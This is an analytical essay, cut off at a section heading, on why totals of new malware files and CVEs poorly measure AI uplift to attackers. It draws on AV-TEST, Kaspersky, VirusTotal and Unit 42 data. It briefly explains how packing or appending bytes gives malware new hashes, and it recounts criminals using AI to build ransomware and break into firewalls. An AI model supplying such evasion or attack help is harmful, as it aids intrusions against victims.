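# Why counts of new threat variants are a poor measure of AI offensive uplift

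## What threat counts measure and what uplift means

Security companies, government agencies and volunteer groups publish running totals of the threats they find. Some count new malware files (programs designed to do harm). Others count phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money, or newly reported software flaws. Since chatbots that can write code and fluent email became widely used, people have often taken growth in these totals as evidence that AI has made attackers stronger.

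That reading is shaky because a total can double without attackers gaining anything, or stay flat while they gain a great deal. Milder versions of both happened in 2010, years before language models could write a phishing email. In its Security Intelligence Report for that year, Microsoft compared the number of active phishing pages it knew of with the number of times users of its browser tried to open one. Each month, the number of pages stayed within about 15% of the six-month average, but attempted visits spiked in June, since phishers can drive more traffic to pages they already run. By December, pages aimed at users of social networks made up 4.2% of active phishing pages but drew 84.5% of attempted visits. The number of sites hosting malware rose slowly through the year, which Microsoft attributed mostly to better detection, while attempted visits to them fell every month from June.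 The browser blocked all these visits, so they measure the attackers' reach, not how much they stole.

### The things people count

Most malware totals count samples, and each sample is one file. According to anti-virus rants' *samples variants and signatures oh my* (2008), analysts tell samples apart by simple binary comparison, so a file that differs by a single byte is a different sample. In practice, they compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Changing any part of a file changes its hash completely, but the two versions may still behave identically.

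A variant is a version of an existing threat that differs in form but does much the same thing. A malware family is a group of samples that analysts judge to come from the same code base. MAEC, a shared format for exchanging malware data, defines it by "common authorship and/or lineage". This judgement is often hard to make. *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) reports that a tool that reconciles the labels of many antivirus products could find no clear family for 54,007 of 172,612 Windows programs from one day's intake at a large security company.

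Counts of software flaws use a different unit, the CVE, which is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. What counts as one CVE depends on rules that can change. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whether two flaws get separate numbers depends mainly on whether someone could fix one without fixing the other. A hundred products that contain the same faulty code share one number, but if a hundred programmers make the same mistake separately, the catalogue should gain a hundred. Under these rules, an organisation that cannot decide whether something is a vulnerability should lean towards assigning a number, and it may later merge or split entries. A CVE records that someone found and disclosed a flaw, not that anyone used it in an attack, and many of the organisations that assign the numbers make the products concerned.

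### Two kinds of uplift

Uplift is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with an AI system, compared with the same attacker using the tools otherwise available. The comparison carries the weight. A criminal who gets working code from a chatbot has gained little if a search engine would have turned up the same code. One developer's wording, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, asks for help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", and that developer proposes to measure it with controlled trials, in which one group has the model and another does not. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes expressing the result as a ratio:

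$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no help, and 5 means a fivefold improvement. An infinite ratio means that people who could not do the task before now can, and the proposal flags such cases for the closest scrutiny. The ratio can be calculated from any measure of performance, from accuracy to items processed per minute. This is convenient but can mislead. A tool that lets someone produce 1,000 altered files an hour instead of one has a ratio of 1,000 on that measure, even if it leads to no additional victims.

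*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), divides uplift into two kinds. Capability uplift lets an attacker carry out more difficult or more effective attacks, while throughput uplift lets an attacker carry out the same attacks faster or against more people.

Counts still matter because of throughput uplift, an increase in the number of attacks that attackers can carry out. Most stages of an intrusion, from choosing a target to writing the message that fools an employee, have needed skilled people, who are scarce. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that substituting AI for that labour could produce far more attacks than before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds that a single actor with fully autonomous tools could launch orders of magnitude more attempts, and that the volume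 of attacks might come to depend more on the AI's capabilities than on the number of attackers.

Something similar has already happened on a modest scale. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Amazon's threat intelligence team found a Russian-speaking criminal had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate network firewalls in 55 countries. Amazon observed the activity between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The intruder used old methods, looking for management ports left open to the internet and getting in through weak passwords. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described these as basic gaps "that AI helped an unsophisticated actor exploit at scale".

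But the same case shows how the published totals can miss throughput uplift. Amazon saw no exploitation of FortiGate vulnerabilities, so the break-ins added no new flaw to the catalogues, and an intruder who logs in with a weak password need not leave a new malware file behind. The totals mostly count items such as flaws and malware files, and the number of these per attack can vary widely, so a count of attacks would be a better measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "volume uplift" this way, as the number of attacks a year relative to a baseline without AI.

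### What goes into a total

A volume count, meaning a measure that gives every item the same weight, is roughly the product of five factors:

$$N = A \times k \times v \times s \times r$$

Here $A$ is the number of attackers, $k$ is the number of attacks each one launches, and $v$ is the number of variants per attack. The counting organisation observes a share $s$ of those variants. This share depends on where the organisation gets its files and on its telemetry, the records that security software sends back from real devices. The counting rule sets $r$, the number of entries the organisation makes for each item it sees.

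The number of successful attacks is a different product, $A \times k \times p$, where $p$ is the average number of victims per attack. It shares only $A$ and $k$ with the variant count. AI can raise either of them, by letting in new attackers or by helping experienced ones work faster, and the count then reflects a real change. But the count omits $p$, where much of any capability uplift would show, and includes $v$, $s$ and $r$, which can all change without any attacker becoming more effective.

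Suppose an attacker runs ten campaigns a year and sends a malicious file to 1,000 people each time. If 2% of them open it, the attacker has 200 victims a year. Suppose also that the organisation counting threats sees every file and records one entry per hash. If the attacker alters the file once per campaign, the count is 10. If a script alters it for every recipient, the count is 10,000, but there are still 200 victims. If the attacker keeps the script and also writes much better covering messages, so that 6% of recipients open the file, the number of victims rises to 600 while the count stays at 10,000.

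| | Files counted in a year | Victims in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One file per campaign | 10 | 200 |
| One file per recipient | 10,000 | 200 |
| One file per recipient, better message | 10,000 | 600 |

Only the second change helps the attacker. It triples the attacker's success without changing the count, whereas the first multiplies the count by a thousand. Choosing better targets would have the same effect as the better message.

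The example makes the counts look slightly worse than they are, because altering files does help attackers. A defender who blocks files by their hash cannot block one that nobody has seen before, so the script would probably gain the attacker a few extra victims. It could not gain a thousand times as many, because even if all 10,000 recipients opened the file, the number of victims would rise only fiftyfold. The measured rise also depends on how many recipients run the organisation's software. If only one in ten does, the organisation will still almost certainly see each of the ten campaign files, because each went to 1,000 people, but it will see only about 1,000 of the 10,000 individual ones. It would then record a hundredfold rise instead of a thousandfold one, so two honest organisations could publish very different growth rates for the same year.

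Attackers routinely altered the malicious file for each victim long before AI could help them do it. According to Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017), about 96% of the malware files that its antivirus program detected and blocked appeared only once, on a single computer. The usual cause is polymorphism, the automatic alteration of a malicious file so that each copy has a new hash but behaves the same way. Allaple, a polymorphic worm that was more than ten years old, accounted for 54,097 of the 172,612 Windows programs, nearly a third, in the intake that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied.

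That intake also gives an idea of how much $s$ can vary. On 18 November 2015, a day the researchers had picked because it was likely to be busy, the company received 1,261,882 files with hashes new to it. About 265,000 of them, a fifth, were components of firmware, the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. These files came in because of VirusTotal, a service through which companies and users share suspicious files, and not because of anything attackers did. VirusTotal had recently begun to analyse firmware, had uploaded it in bulk, and had asked other companies to do the same.

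Even a careful organisation can get the counting rule wrong. Shadowserver, which collects malware samples, admitted in *How do you lose 30 million malicious samples?* that it had overstated its total by 30 million files over eight years. Its system checked whether a file was unique only within a given period, and the running total added the periods together, so files that appeared in more than one period were counted more than once.

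### Other measures, and five tests for them

Three kinds of measure try to get closer to what attackers can do. A novelty-weighted measure gives more weight to items unlike those seen before, such as new families or techniques. It can produce a far smaller number than a raw count of variants. MacSurfer's *The malware numbers game* reports that the antivirus company Symantec added 66 new named entries to its threat list in one March, about two a day. A cost-based measure tracks the money, time or skill an attacker needs for one success. The case for it comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who argue that the main danger from AI is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to keep amateurs out. An outcome-based measure tracks intrusions, financial losses, or known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws with evidence of use in a real attack.

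None of these is sound merely because it is more refined than a raw count. Five tests apply to all of them.

1. Does the measure move when capability moves? In the toy example the file count fails outright, since success triples and the count stays at 10,000. A count of victims passes.

2. Does it stay still otherwise? The firmware uploads are one failure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point to another: the phishing count kept by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, rose gradually until March 2023 and then suddenly dropped, which the group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. They infer that writing the emails was probably never what held phishers back.

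3. Can anyone attribute a change to AI? Uplift is a comparison, and a public total comes without the other half of it, the world in which attackers had no AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in the summary by Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, finds strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. It remains uncertain whether this has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because causation is hard to prove. A controlled trial does better here, at the price of studying volunteers on a set task instead of criminals at work.

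4. Does it arrive in time to act on? This test pulls against the first. Losses and confirmed intrusions are close to what people care about, but they become known only after the harm, sometimes long after. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence before attackers have had the chance to use it.

5. Is it hard to game? Anyone with a tool that alters files automatically can add samples by the hundred thousand, and a company that sells protection has no commercial reason to prefer the smaller of two defensible totals. The incentive reverses for an AI developer whose model needs extra safeguards once a score passes some limit.

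## Half a million new malware files a day

In March 2026, the German testing institute AV-TEST reported on its web page *Malware* that it was recording over 450,000 new malicious programs and potentially unwanted applications a day. The page, which charts the malicious programs the institute has recorded since 1984, had the same sentence with the same figure in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

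One of the longest-running malware counts shows no sign of an effect from AI over the four years in which chatbots became able to write working code. That is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. "Over 450,000" is a minimum, so it would still be true if the actual number had doubled, and the institute may not have updated it.

The institute's earlier figures changed much more, and language models cannot have been the cause. *AV-TEST estimates 12 million new malware variants per month* (Paganini, 2015) quoted the institute's January 2015 page, which reported over 390,000 new malicious programs a day. The annual total rose from 83 million in 2013 to 143 million in 2014, barely changed in 2015, and then fell for two years. AV-TEST's *Security Report 2018/19* (2019) gave a daily average of 376,639 for 2018, still below the 2014 level.

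Each year Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, publishes the average number of malicious files it detects per day, based on telemetry from its customers' devices. Its *The number of the year* (2025) gives 500,000 a day for the twelve months to October 2025, up 7%. CNews' *Решения «Лаборатории Касперского» ежедневно обнаруживают 522 тыс. новых вредоносных файлов* (2026) reports 522,000 for the following twelve months, up 4.4%. Antipov's *У Касперского опять аврал* (2026) lists the company's figures back to 2021. The table compares them with the institute's figures, converting the institute's yearly totals up to 2017 to daily averages.

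| Year | AV-TEST, new files a day | Kaspersky, new files a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 228,000 | |
| 2014 | 392,000 | |
| 2015 | 395,000 | |
| 2016 | 348,000 | |
| 2017 | 333,000 | |
| 2018 | 377,000 | |
| 2021 | | 380,000 |
| 2022 | over 450,000 | 403,000 |
| 2023 | | 411,000 |
| 2024 | | 467,000 |
| 2025 | | 500,000 |
| 2026 | over 450,000 | 522,000 |

Kaspersky's series grew fastest in 2024, by almost 14%. Its growth has slowed in both years since, while AI models were improving quickly. No increase in either column is close to the 72% jump of 2014.

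### What else moves the totals

Part of the rise in the institute's count since 2018 may come from a broader definition. The wording Paganini quoted covered malicious programs, and the current wording adds potentially unwanted applications, such as tools that track a user's browsing for advertisers. Between January 2018 and March 2019, AV-TEST recorded about 35,000 new unwanted programs a day for Windows alone. If its 2018 total covered only malware, as the wording suggests, adding these programs would account for nearly half of the increase to 450,000.

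The institute also reclassified its past data in the 2018/19 report. It moved malware that runs in web browsers, previously counted under Windows or "Other", into its own category. The overall total seems not to have changed, since the 143 million for 2014 matches the number published at the time. But the Windows figures no longer matched those in earlier reports, so comparing Windows malware across two editions would have shown a change caused by the reclassification.

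Defenders can push the count up too. In January 2018, after the disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors, AV-TEST saw a sharp rise in files that might exploit them. Most were test files that manufacturers and security companies were using to check their own products. AV-TEST also thought better antivirus software had contributed to the rise in Windows malware, because criminals had to produce new files faster to stay in business.

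The number of distinct malicious files can rise even as a smaller share of users encounters threats, as happened with Kaspersky's users in 2026. The share who encountered a threat from the web fell from 27% in 2025 to 22.4% in 2026, and the share who encountered one on their device fell from 33% to 29.5%. Kaspersky's mix of customers may have changed between the two years, so the decline doesn't prove that computers became safer. As Antipov notes, Kaspersky's software blocked all of the attacks it reported, so none of these figures counts infections.

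Companies nevertheless present such numbers alongside claims about AI. Kaspersky's head of threat research, Alexander Liskin, says that AI helps criminals automate and scale up their attacks. The company also reports that detections of malicious and unwanted programs posing as ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools tripled. That shows the names of AI tools are good bait, since a criminal can rename an old file "ChatGPT" without using any AI. The security company WatchGuard announced a 171% rise in unique malware in one quarter and described its findings as "shaped by the AI boom". Those findings also included a decline in ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files for ransom.

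### How one program becomes many files

Most attackers who want a new hash do not write a new program. The usual method is packing, which works as follows.

1. The attacker writes the malicious program and compiles it once.
2. A tool called a packer compresses or encrypts the program's code.
3. The packer attaches a short routine that restores the code in memory when a victim opens the file.
4. For the next copy, the packer encrypts the same code with a different key. The bytes on disk change, and the hash with them, but the code that ends up running is the same.

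A new hash requires even less than this. Windows ignores extra data at the end of a program file, so an attacker can change the file's hash by adding a few random bytes there, without affecting what the program does. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so one malicious program could yield enough distinct files to match Kaspersky's daily count for 22 years.

Some malware varies without a packer. Virut, for instance, inserts itself into other programs, and every program it infects becomes a new malicious file. The worm Allaple writes different copies of itself on each machine it reaches.

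Antivirus products also look for features that the copies share, which gives attackers a reason to change more than a few bytes. In *The Polymorphism Maze*, Vitale, Aonzo and colleagues measured how much files in the same malware family differ. They split 66,160 Windows malware files from 743 families into as many as 12 components each, such as the headers and the main code section, and compared the files in each family pair by pair. In two-thirds of the families, no component was the same in most pairs. They could trace the variation to a single cause in only 12.8% of families. A comparison that tolerated small differences left only about 20 families whose files had nothing in common, but it also counted some headers as similar when important fields differed.

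Some of the variety came from damaged files. Vitale and colleagues found that 3.6% of the files they first collected were incomplete, for example because a capture from network traffic missed part of the file. In the Spybot family, 80 samples with different hashes were the same program cut off at different points, and none of them could run.

A language model can also produce variants by rewriting a program's source code. But packers have made new hashes automatically for decades, so the uplift for this one task must be close to zero. Rewriting might help more against products that look at behaviour, but no one could tell the two cases apart from a count of hashes.

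### One day's files, taken apart

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues wanted to know how many of the files the security company received in a day deserved a person's attention. They took the Windows programs from its intake of 18 November 2015 and removed those they could explain with automatic tools.

They first used antivirus labels to place 69% of the files in 1,057 families. Two old families, Allaple and Virut, together made up 41% of all the Windows programs.

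Next, they ran every file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. Among the files without a family name, 32,532 did nothing malicious there. Malware can detect a sandbox and stay inactive, so the researchers tried these files in a second one built on different technology, and later had people examine some of them. They estimated that 27,251 had never run properly. Some were corrupted or lacked a component, and others crashed or needed someone to click a button.

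The researchers then compared the sandbox reports of the files that had shown some activity, leaving out Allaple. They sorted 58,018 files into 1,853 clusters of files that behaved very similarly, so an analyst could judge a whole cluster by checking two or three files. If nearly all the files in a cluster belonged to one known family, the researchers gave the unnamed ones that family's name.

These steps left 26,192 files, about 15% of the Windows programs. Six of the company's malware analysts examined random samples of these files, spending 30 seconds to 90 minutes on each one. The researchers estimated from the analysts' verdicts that 63% to 72% of the 26,192 files were harmless.

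| Stage | Files |
|---|---|
| New files of all types | 1,261,882 |
| Windows programs | 172,612 |
| Left after automatic filtering | 26,192 |
| Malicious and in working order (estimate) | 5,400 to 7,600 |

The first drop in the table reflects the study's scope, since documents and web pages can also carry attacks. Of the Windows programs, which are the fair basis for comparison, 3% to 4% were working malware that the automatic tools had failed to explain. The analysts were confident of their verdict on more than 70% of these without a deeper look.

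The other 96% or so did contain a lot of malware. Virut is old, but it can still damage an unprotected computer. The filtering removed repetition, which made up most of the daily total. The remainder is small but shouldn't be dismissed. As the researchers point out, the next Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, could have been among those 26,192 files. It would add one to a daily total, the same as each copy of Allaple.

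The number of files matters to a security company whatever they contain. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimated that processing the day's Windows programs within a day would take about 600 machines, and that one person would need more than 100 working days to look quickly at the remainder. Attackers who flood the system with copies create real work for defenders, and a count of files is a sensible way to plan for it.

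### A year of VirusTotal

van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, worked on a far larger scale. They collected the scan reports for 235 million files that reached the service between December 2020 and December 2021. VirusTotal had never seen 89% of these files before.

Most of these files were only superficially new. The researchers could assign 62% of them to a family from the first scan alone, because antivirus products already had signatures that matched them. Only 0.3% got past every product at first and were later flagged by at least four. Half of these took more than a week to catch. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since most files were scanned only once and any later detection would have been missed. Even 0.3% is about 600,000 files, or more than 1,600 a day. Tracking only those files over time would reveal more about attackers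 than tracking all 235 million.

The number of malicious files also depends on the rule for calling a file malicious. In the last month of the same study, VirusTotal received about 1.03 million new files a day and ran each through as many as 70 antivirus products. If one detection is enough, 47% of the new files were malicious, or roughly 480,000 a day. If the rule requires four, the share drops to 41%, or roughly 420,000 a day. Researchers use both rules, and the difference of about 60,000 files a day is almost three times the 2026 increase in Kaspersky's daily average, which was 22,000.

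The count of new files also depends on how much security companies share. The number of files new to VirusTotal grew until 2019 and then fell over the next two years. Van Liebergen and colleagues suggest that some security companies had begun to share less. Anyone who used this number to measure attackers' strength would have concluded that attackers were getting weaker.

Even the biggest collections cover only a small part of the malware in circulation. The researchers compared the VirusTotal files with telemetry from tens of millions of Windows devices running another large security company's antivirus program. Only 1.8% of the files that at least one product on VirusTotal had flagged also appeared on those devices.

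All of the files in the two studies date from before ChatGPT, so language models could have had little to do with the repetition that made up most of the daily totals. The studies cannot show what the totals consist of now. If the share of new files with a recognisable family has since fallen well below 62%, that would deserve far more attention than another 4% or 7% rise in the total.

### Samples and devices

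Van Liebergen and colleagues also used the telemetry to compare the number of samples in each family with the number of devices on which the family appeared. The two rankings were almost unrelated. None of the ten largest families of Windows programs on VirusTotal was among the ten most widespread on real devices.

| Family | Samples | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Berbew | 19.4 million | fewer than 2,000 |
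| Dinwod | 9.4 million | fewer than 2,000 |
| Virlock | 7.9 million | 3,300 |
| InstallCore | 46,758 | 1.5 million |
| Winactivator | 10,871 | 2.0 million |
| DotSetupIo | 198 | 1.1 million |

Berbew had at least 9,700 samples for every device it reached:

$$\frac{19{,}400{,}000 \text{ samples}}{2{,}000 \text{ devices}} = 9{,}700 \text{ samples per device}$$

For Winactivator the relation runs the other way, with about 184 devices for every sample:

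$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000 \text{ devices}}{10{,}871 \text{ samples}} \approx 184 \text{ devices per sample}$$

Winactivator reached at least a thousand times as many devices as Berbew, with fewer samples. The sample counts imply that an average Winactivator file reached more than a million times as many devices as an average Berbew file, but this overstates the contrast because the two counts were made differently. The figures for the first three families cover everything on VirusTotal, while those for the last three cover only files that also appeared in the telemetry. Winactivator may therefore have had many more samples that never turned up on a device, though still fewer than Berbew, which was the largest family on VirusTotal.

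A second problem also biases the comparison in Winactivator's favor. The researchers matched files to devices by hash, so they would have missed any Berbew infection that produced only copies nobody had sent to VirusTotal. This is much more likely for a family that changes with every copy. But even if the matching had found only one in a hundred of the devices with Berbew, the true number would be below 200,000, a tenth of Winactivator's.

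A device count measures reach, which is closer to what matters than the number of files, but it leaves out how bad each case is. The ten most widespread families were all unwanted programs, a category that includes adware, whereas worms and viruses dominated the top of the VirusTotal list. Two million computers with a nuisance program may well represent less harm than a single hospital locked by ransomware.

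### Counting families instead

Counting malware families instead of files would make Berbew's 19.4 million files add only one to the total, but nobody can say with much confidence how many families there are. Vitale and colleagues point out that, after decades of work, researchers still have no precise definition of a malware family.

The labelling tool that van Liebergen and colleagues used produced 74,360 different family names for their year of files, and 56% of those names appeared on only one sample each. The researchers checked a selection of the unfamiliar single-sample names by hand and found that 89% were random-looking strings, such as "aapw", that identify one antivirus signature or one variant rather than a family. After allowing for such errors, they estimated that the files came from about 33,800 families. Only about 4,900 names had at least 100 samples, and only 2,391 were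 on the researchers' own list of known families, which they had roughly doubled during the study. The same files can therefore yield anywhere from 2,391 to 74,360 families, a 31-fold difference, depending on what the person counting accepts as a family.

Malware labels can also hide new families. The most common label for Windows malware in AV-TEST's 2018 data was "Agent", with 11% of the total. The institute uses it as a catch-all for Trojans it does not attribute to any particular family. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues also found clusters of files that behaved alike but carried different names, sometimes as similar as "backupmypc" and "mypcbackup", which makes the number of families look larger than it is.

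Family labels are especially misleading for judging the effect of AI because older malware is more likely to have one. The tool used on the VirusTotal files could name 97.8% of the samples in a research collection from 2012, but only 64.3% of those from 2021. Part of the difference is that researchers had selected the older files but not the newer ones. The rest reflects the time analysts need to study a family and agree on a name. A chart of unnamed malware would therefore tend to rise towards the present even if attackers had changed nothing.

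## 405 malware samples linked to AI

General malware totals mix AI-written files with everything else. A more direct approach is to check whether malware with some link to AI reaches real computers. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) does this for 405 samples. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and endpoint protection (security software that runs on individual computers). Only 12 of the 405 samples (3.0%) turned up on Palo Alto Networks customers' machines.

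### The list and the search

Unit 42 took its samples from VirusTotal, published research, and WildFire, the company's own sandbox service. Its inclusion rule was deliberately broad. AI could be a working part of the malware, part of how it reached victims, or just part of its branding. The samples ranged from ransomware agents that call a language model while they run to ordinary programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency and had "ChatGPT" in their filename.

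The researchers then searched for the 405 hashes in telemetry from Cortex XDR, the company's endpoint product, from December 2024 to June 2025, excluding test accounts. They also searched WildFire's records of files that firewalls and endpoint software had submitted for analysis from June 2024 to June 2025, and found about 15 to 20 of the hashes there. So the share of samples that no customer encountered is at most about 96%, slightly less than the 97% Unit 42 reports.

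Most of the samples that never reached customers were not meant to attack anyone. The largest group consisted of technique demonstrations. Some of the ransomware in this group directed payment to the Bitcoin Genesis Block address, from which nobody can recover the money. Other samples targeted only the machine they ran on, or kept detailed debugging logs that a working criminal would switch off. Many had entered the databases through a single upload from a university or security research organisation.

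A second group came from companies testing their own defences. Their security teams, or services that simulate attacks for them, uploaded AI malware they had read about to see whether their security products would catch it. These uploads often came in bursts during office hours in one time zone. The third group was conventional malware in an installer that imitated an AI product. It can harm people who download it, but its only connection to AI is the name of the product it imitates.

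The study has no comparison group of ordinary malware against which to judge the 3.0%. The closest substitute is van Liebergen and colleagues' finding that 1.8% of flagged VirusTotal files also appeared on real devices. The two figures come from different companies and years, and Unit 42 picked its samples by hand, so the comparison doesn't show that AI malware spreads better. But most malware in public collections never appears in any one company's telemetry, whether or not AI was involved. The remaining 97% is therefore only weak evidence that AI malware does worse than other malware, though it is good evidence that the size of a collection doesn't measure the size of the threat.

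### Twelve files, five families, one recipe app

The 12 samples reached organisations in three countries. Unit 42's text lists seven variants of the FunkSec ransomware and one sample from each of four other malware families, a total of 11. The table of hashes at the end of the study lists eight FunkSec files, which would bring the total to 12, so eight is probably correct.

| Family | Hashes | Organisations reached | Link to AI |
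|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | not stated | AI probably helped write the code |
| Recipe Lister, fake recipe app | 1 | more than 50 | branding, according to Unit 42 |
| Oyster, a backdoor giving remote access | 1 | not stated | AI-written delivery code, according to Unit 42 |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords and other data | 1 | not stated | AI played a part in the chain of infection |
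| A fake component of the antivirus program 360 Total Security | 1 | not stated | arrived alongside AI-branded lures |

FunkSec accounts for two-thirds of the hashes but is only one of the five families. Recipe Lister reached the most organisations. This single file appeared at more than 50 of them and set off over 9,600 alerts, more than any other sample in the study. Yet a count of hashes gives it one-eighth of FunkSec's weight.

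Recipe Lister's link to AI is also among the weakest. Unit 42 calls it a "trojanized AI application" and cites it as proof that AI brands make good bait. But security5magics' *TamperedChef* (2025), which analyzes a file with the same hash, describes a working recipe finder with hidden code and mentions no AI branding. The connection may come from Recipe Lister's wider family of fake apps, known as both TamperedChef and EvilAI. In a separate study of that family, Unit 42 places the company that signed Recipe Lister in a cluster of campaigns whose code varies widely, and suggests that either several development teams or generative AI could explain the variety. The most widespread "AI malware" in the 405-sample study may therefore be linked to AI only by name, contain some AI-generated code, or have no connection to AI.

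Some of the eight FunkSec samples may have reached customers through security tests rather than attacks. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) published all eight hashes on 10 January 2025, early in the period that Unit 42 searched, so anyone testing their defences could have looked up the files from then on. Unit 42 left out test accounts and judged the 12 samples to be genuine attacks, but a security team can also run a test on an ordinary company computer.

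### Seven builds in six days

FunkSec is the study's strongest example of real help from AI. Check Point Research found that the group's published scripts contained long comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The group also said it had used AI. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) adds that the ransomware has encryption flaws specific to templates from WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safeguards. CrowdStrike, like Palo Alto Networks, sells endpoint protection.

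Unit 42 instead points to the pace of development. The seven variants in its text date from 1 to 6 January 2025, and it argues that seven builds in six days suggest a language model was helping. This is weak evidence, because a programmer can make a new build by compiling the code with one command. The FunkSec files contain the path of a debugging file, with names such as "Funksec" and "Darkzone", so renaming the project and compiling again would give a new hash even if the program worked the same way. Criminals also rebuild for reasons unrelated to AI. The operators of TamperedChef-style apps do it every week to every month, with minor changes, to evade products that look for known files.

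The seven builds do show that someone was working on the program. Check Point Research reports that the group advertised new features with each version, so some of the changes were probably real. But Unit 42 did not compare the code of successive builds or estimate how long a similar programmer would have needed without AI, and both steps are necessary to show that AI sped up the work.

Speed is also weak evidence of quality, because an author who keeps fixing a broken program also produces many builds. Check Point Research found that the program calls its folder-encrypting function from five places, where typical ransomware would call it once. *Decrypted* (Zezula, 2025), which came with a free tool for recovering files that FunkSec had encrypted, reports that the samples "mostly fail to work".

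FunkSec's victim count also made the group look strong. In December 2024 it claimed more than 85 victims, the most of any ransomware group that month. Much of the data it leaked was recycled from older hacks, and The Record reported at the time that none of the listed victims had publicly confirmed an attack. The list reached 113 names before the group stopped adding to it in March 2025.

AI may still have helped the group. Check Point Research thinks an inexperienced person wrote the ransomware. If that person could not have written any without AI, the uplift ratio was theoretically infinite, even though the resulting program rarely worked.

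### What the search would have missed

Unit 42 concludes that AI helps people create malware but has not helped them deploy it successfully against defended networks. Kovacs (2026) made the same claim in the headline *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that few of the 405 files reached the company's customers before July 2025 and that its products blocked those that did.

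The age of the data is a serious problem. The study came out in August 2026, with that month in its title, but its telemetry ends in June 2025, so it could not include any sample that attackers built later. Much stronger models were released in those 14 months. Even the study's account of Recipe Lister's reach may be out of date, because TamperedChef began to spread widely only in June 2025, the last month of the search.

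Searching by hash can find a listed file on a computer even if no security product flagged it. But the search would miss a copy of one of the 405 files if an attacker had changed it before sending it to a customer, as polymorphic malware does automatically. It would also miss any malicious file that nobody had yet identified and added to the list.

Recipe Lister shows how a file can stay off such a list for a while. It carried a valid signature from a registered company, which at first kept Unit 42's products from flagging it on sight. The analyst behind security5magics ran it for at least an hour and saw nothing malicious. Palo Alto Networks says a combination of other checks stopped the file on every protected computer. The company sells those products, so it has an interest in the finding that they already stop AI malware, and its telemetry is the only evidence for that finding.

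The hardest problem is that AI-written code may show no sign of its origin. All 405 samples were included because someone had noticed a link to AI, so the count favours careless authors and people who wanted the link to be seen. AI's role in VoidLink, a sophisticated set of tools for breaking into Linux cloud servers, nearly went unnoticed. Cybersecurity Help's *VoidLink malware likely built by a single developer using AI* reports that researchers first took it for the work of highly skilled Chinese-speaking developers, then found a directory that its creator had left open, with source code, plans and files from an AI coding assistant. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes that AI wrote almost all of it, probably under one person's direction. Elastic's *Illuminating VoidLink* reports that the developer went from an idea to a working implant in under a week. A more careful developer's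 work would not have appeared in any count of AI malware, although uplift to such developers matters most.

AI can also help an attacker who needs little malware. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, published soon after the study, describes a criminal whose AI agents broke into a company's network through a public interface, searched its code for passwords, and took over its administrative accounts in less than 10 hours. Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks. The agents were therefore at least 8 times faster if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, and about 34 times faster if it means working around the clock. The estimate is the investigators' judgement, not the result of a trial, but even the lower figure would be substantial throughput uplift. The attacker used no new zero-day, and the intrusion would add very little to a collection of malware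 samples.

### Other rules for counting AI malware

A different rule produced a collection 55 times as large. The security company Arctic Wolf searched malware databases for signs of AI in the files themselves, such as emoji, unusually long comments, and keys for AI services. Between February 2025 and February 2026 it found 22,331 files, but could link only 1.4% of them to known attackers or targeted attacks. Some of the files could not run because the model had made up a component.

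Signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of the files when Arctic Wolf collected them. This seems to contradict Unit 42's confidence in existing defences, but the undetected files may have included broken or harmless ones as well as new and dangerous ones, and the percentage does not separate them. In Arctic Wolf's own laboratory tests, its products blocked most of the samples before they ran.

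The monthly figures are no better as a measure of uplift. They rose from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, which Arctic Wolf connects with the January release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They peaked at 2,454 in August and were at 2,049 in January 2026. Attackers' use of AI may have levelled off, or attackers may have started removing the emoji used to link files to AI.

Recorded Future's *AI Malware* proposes a much stricter rule, which counts only malicious software whose development or behaviour depends on generative AI. This excludes a cryptocurrency miner named after ChatGPT and probably the fake antivirus component in Unit 42's twelve. But "depends" is hard to apply to code that a person could have written without help. To decide, an analyst has to know what the malware's author could have done without AI, which is the question of uplift itself and can't be answered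 by inspecting the file.

### CrowdStrike's 89%

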